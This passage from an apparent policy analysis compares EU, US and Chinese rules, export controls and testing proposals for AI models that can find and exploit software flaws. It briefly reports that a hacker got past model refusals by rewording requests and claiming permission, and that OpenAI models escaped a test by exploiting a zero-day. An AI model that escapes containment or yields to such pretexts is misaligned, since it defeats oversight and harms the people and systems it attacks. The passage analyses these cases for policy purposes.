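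A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to the companies whose products contain the flaws. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The company that sold the hospital its scan archive would have to report attacks on the flaw in the image library. An AI developer whose model finds the same flaw has no such duty, and the Act doesn't require anyone to report a flaw that nobody has attacked. Disclosure of most flaws that AI systems find therefore still depends on voluntary policies.

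### The United States

The federal government relies mostly on cooperation. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test new models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, adds another voluntary scheme. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

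Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days and that many companies wanted less. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the cut "a game changer" because laboratories could take part without delaying a release. But a review that doesn't delay a release gives defenders less time than the median organisation takes just to install existing patches.

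In September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it.

The government has one compulsory tool, export controls, which it briefly placed on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. These controls work on a hosted model because the developer can refuse foreign customers.

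California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Catastrophic risks include a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The same attack directed step by step by a criminal falls outside that part of the definition. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

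Members of Congress have proposed going further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and generally to carry out the agency's recommendations. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. A separate bill would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices, which would protect those devices from the models themselves but not from attackers who use the models.

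The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* notes that a kill switch can't disable models whose weights people have already downloaded. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one Democrat is already rewriting another bill to widen the reporting of safety incidents.

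### China

China has come closest to a rule on model weights. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a list of exports that need a licence or are banned. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the thresholds. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten in certain abilities. Exporting an AI system that finds software flaws would also need a licence if the system exceeds set benchmarks. Above certain thresholds, the proposal would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical systems.

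The list was still a draft on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). However, an announcement by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), already requires companies to register before they export any technology on the draft list.

GLM-5.3 is below the thresholds for size and computing power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no Z.ai model exceeds 2 trillion parameters and that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The top-ten test is much vaguer, because it can be based on specialised skills, safety or popularity, and the draft names no ranking body. GLM-5.3 would probably have met this test in August because of its scores for finding flaws.

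Even so, the draft would probably not have stopped Z.ai from publishing. In answers to reporters, carried in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences to companies that open-source restricted AI technology. Technology that is already public would need no licence. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state-media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered and completed open releases within a week of the announcement.

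The ban on malicious-code technology could be harder to get around, because Akin mentions automatic licences only for restricted technologies. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general model that can write exploits. If Chinese developers fear that it would, they have a reason to publish their next models before the list becomes final.

### Why publication escapes export controls

Older controls on hacking tools also exempt what is public. Since 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls, has covered systems that create, deliver or control "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to send a foreign vendor an exploit proving that its product was vulnerable. In 2017 the member states exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. A laboratory can therefore send a working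 exploit to the image library's maintainers in another country to help them repair the flaw, but the exemption doesn't cover selling the same exploit to a foreign spy agency.

Wassenaar's controls also exclude software in the public domain, so an author may need a licence to sell an attack framework to a few foreign customers but does not need one to give it to everybody. China is not a member, and its 2021 rules restrict what researchers may tell foreigners about unpatched flaws.

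The US made the same exception when it tried to control model weights in January 2025. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The rule measured power by the number of operations used in training, so each larger open release would have exempted more closed models. The Commerce Department formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

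These exemptions make sense because they protect research, and requiring a licence for something anyone can download would achieve nothing. But they also mean that the lightest rules apply to the kind of release that nobody can reverse.

### Three releases under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply to a model like Mythos 5, the weights of GLM-5.3, and ARTEX, the agent framework that one developer put on GitHub.

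| | Closed model from a large US laboratory | GLM-5.3's weights | ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All systemic-risk duties | The same duties if training passed 10²⁵ operations or the Commission designates the model | No duties for models, because ARTEX is not one |
| US federal rules | Voluntary testing; possible export controls | No duty on Z.ai before publication | No duty before publication |
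| California | Risk plan, reports on new models, incident reports | None, because training was below 10²⁶ operations | None |
| China's draft list | Does not apply | Exempt, because the weights are public | Exempt, because the code is public |
| Who could act | European Commission, California's attorney general, US Commerce Department | Chinese authorities; the Commission, if the EU duties apply | Chinese police; GitHub, by removing its copy |

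Authorities abroad have some leverage over Z.ai because it does business outside China. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and it offers models through Amazon's cloud service, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. If GLM-5.3 poses systemic risk, Z.ai must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission could then fine the company, though it would struggle to collect if Z.ai had few assets in Europe. US officials could put pressure on Amazon. A fine or US pressure might make Z.ai more careful with its next model, but attackers who already have GLM-5.3 could still use it.

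Autumn-27, who published ARTEX, has no turnover on which to base a fine. Criminal law could apply to him, depending on what he knew and intended. Under the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, states agree to punish people who distribute attack tools intending others to use them for crimes. The convention excludes tools for authorised testing. China has not joined the treaty, but its criminal law covers people who supply programs made specifically for breaking into computers, or who supply a tool knowing that someone will use it for such a crime.

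Autumn-27 described ARTEX as a tool for authorised tests and withdrew it when the misuse became public, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove either. South Korea could not bring him to trial without China's help, because China doesn't extradite its own citizens. The US order directs prosecutors towards people who use AI to break into computers and does not mention those who publish the tools.

### Preparing, testing or publishing

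In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" and urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe they can keep AI that can find and exploit software flaws from attackers.

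Uren supports that view with the case of a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations, and the hacker got round those flags by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission. This is strong evidence that a developer can't recognise an attack from the wording of requests alone. It is weaker evidence about tiered access, since an identity check might have stopped him.

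The laboratories that sell closed models want governments to test models. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the US government to build the capacity to assess American and foreign models for national-security risks. OpenAI went further in June 2026 and called for compulsory tests by CAISI before release. The Decoder points out that compulsory reviews would favour large, wealthy companies and could push cheap Chinese models out of the American market. These effects are a reason to examine who writes the tests, but they don't disprove the danger.

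In July, Microsoft, Palantir, the French developer Mistral AI and other companies signed an open letter, quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, in favour of open weights. They argued that open weights make AI cheaper to adapt and strengthen competition, which keeps its gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation adds that people can repair vulnerabilities they can see. This is a good answer to worries about flaws in an open model, but it doesn't address the worry that an open model could find flaws in somebody else's software.

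Supporters of open weights can also point to how widely Americans already use Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November which found that 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. If the US restricted only its own developers, it would lose whatever influence they have over how open models are tested and released, while attackers could still get open models from China.

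### Testing before release

An outside test helps most if a bad result can stop the release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was published on 8 July, 22 days after the weights, so it could inform defenders but came too late to affect the release decision. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 while it was still a hosted model, but they had no power to stop its Chinese developer from publishing the weights.

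Compulsory testing takes developers' time and gives the tester power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told reporters that even the voluntary order gives the NSA's director so much discretion that a government could target companies it dislikes (CBN, *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). Published criteria would limit that discretion but would also help developers train for the test.

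A test also can't measure what further training will add, as Z.ai's quick progress from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. Testing can itself do damage. In the July test that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a zero-day in the software that was their only link to the outside.

### A delay tied to patching

A fixed delay, such as the 24 weeks in Landolt and colleagues' model, ends whether or not maintainers have fixed the flaws. A developer could instead promise to wait until maintainers have fixed, say, 80% of the flaws it has reported. This would measure protection directly, but the wait could be long. By early November, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports and knew of 629 patches, or about 90 a month since April. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to reach 80%, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true wait would be shorter,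 since some reports don't need a patch.

The rule would also reward a developer for searching less thoroughly, because each flaw it didn't report would bring the release closer. The rule would be more workable if it counted only severe flaws in very widely used software, let an outside body choose that software, and set a maximum delay. It should also count installed patches, because otherwise the model would be released just as attackers could start patch diffing.

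### Notice to maintainers

Telling maintainers about a release a few weeks ahead takes a developer almost no effort, so even a single author like Autumn-27 can follow this norm. Maintainers can then postpone other work, arrange for someone to read reports, and ask the developer to search their code first. But a warning doesn't give them more time or staff, and volunteers may learn only that they will soon have more reports than they can read.

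The June order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the US Treasury, to coordinate who searches which software, confirm flaws, and set priorities for patches. This could prevent a lot of duplicated work, since several teams independently found the same weakness in PHP. But a central store of unpatched flaws would be valuable to thieves. Foreign maintainers may also distrust the clearinghouse because the NSA, which helped set it up, lost control of its EternalBlue exploit.

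### Publishing weights after hosted access

A developer can sell hosted access for some months before it publishes the weights. During that time, it can see how people misuse the model, and defenders can use the model on their own code. Users who need to run the model privately have to wait. Z.ai's two-week gap was too short for most of this monitoring and defensive work.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, the government would let them cooperate on security without breaking competition law. A schedule would give maintainers a date to prepare for. It would also pressure laboratories to publish on that date, so the evaluators would need the power to cancel a release. A rival's release would cut short the maintainers' head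 start.

### Shorter disclosure deadlines

Shorter deadlines leave less time for someone else to find the same flaw, and they suit companies with paid engineers, but a 30-day limit would have expired long before PHP's maintainers had their patch. A developer could base the deadline on the maintainers' capacity and give more time to projects that show they are working on a fix. Some vendors would abuse extensions, so those need a limit too.

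### Funds for patching

Money for repairs protects users from every kind of attacker, including those who run open-weight models or have stolen someone's access. It also makes notice and head starts more useful, just as faster installation does in Commey's formula. OpenAI has started Patch the Planet, an initiative with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software, and Anthropic has its own fund.

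Everyone benefits from a repaired library whether or not they paid for it, so each company has a reason to let others pay. Donors also tend to pay for tools, and the June order directs officials to look for grants for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. But PHP's maintainers lacked people to make repairs.
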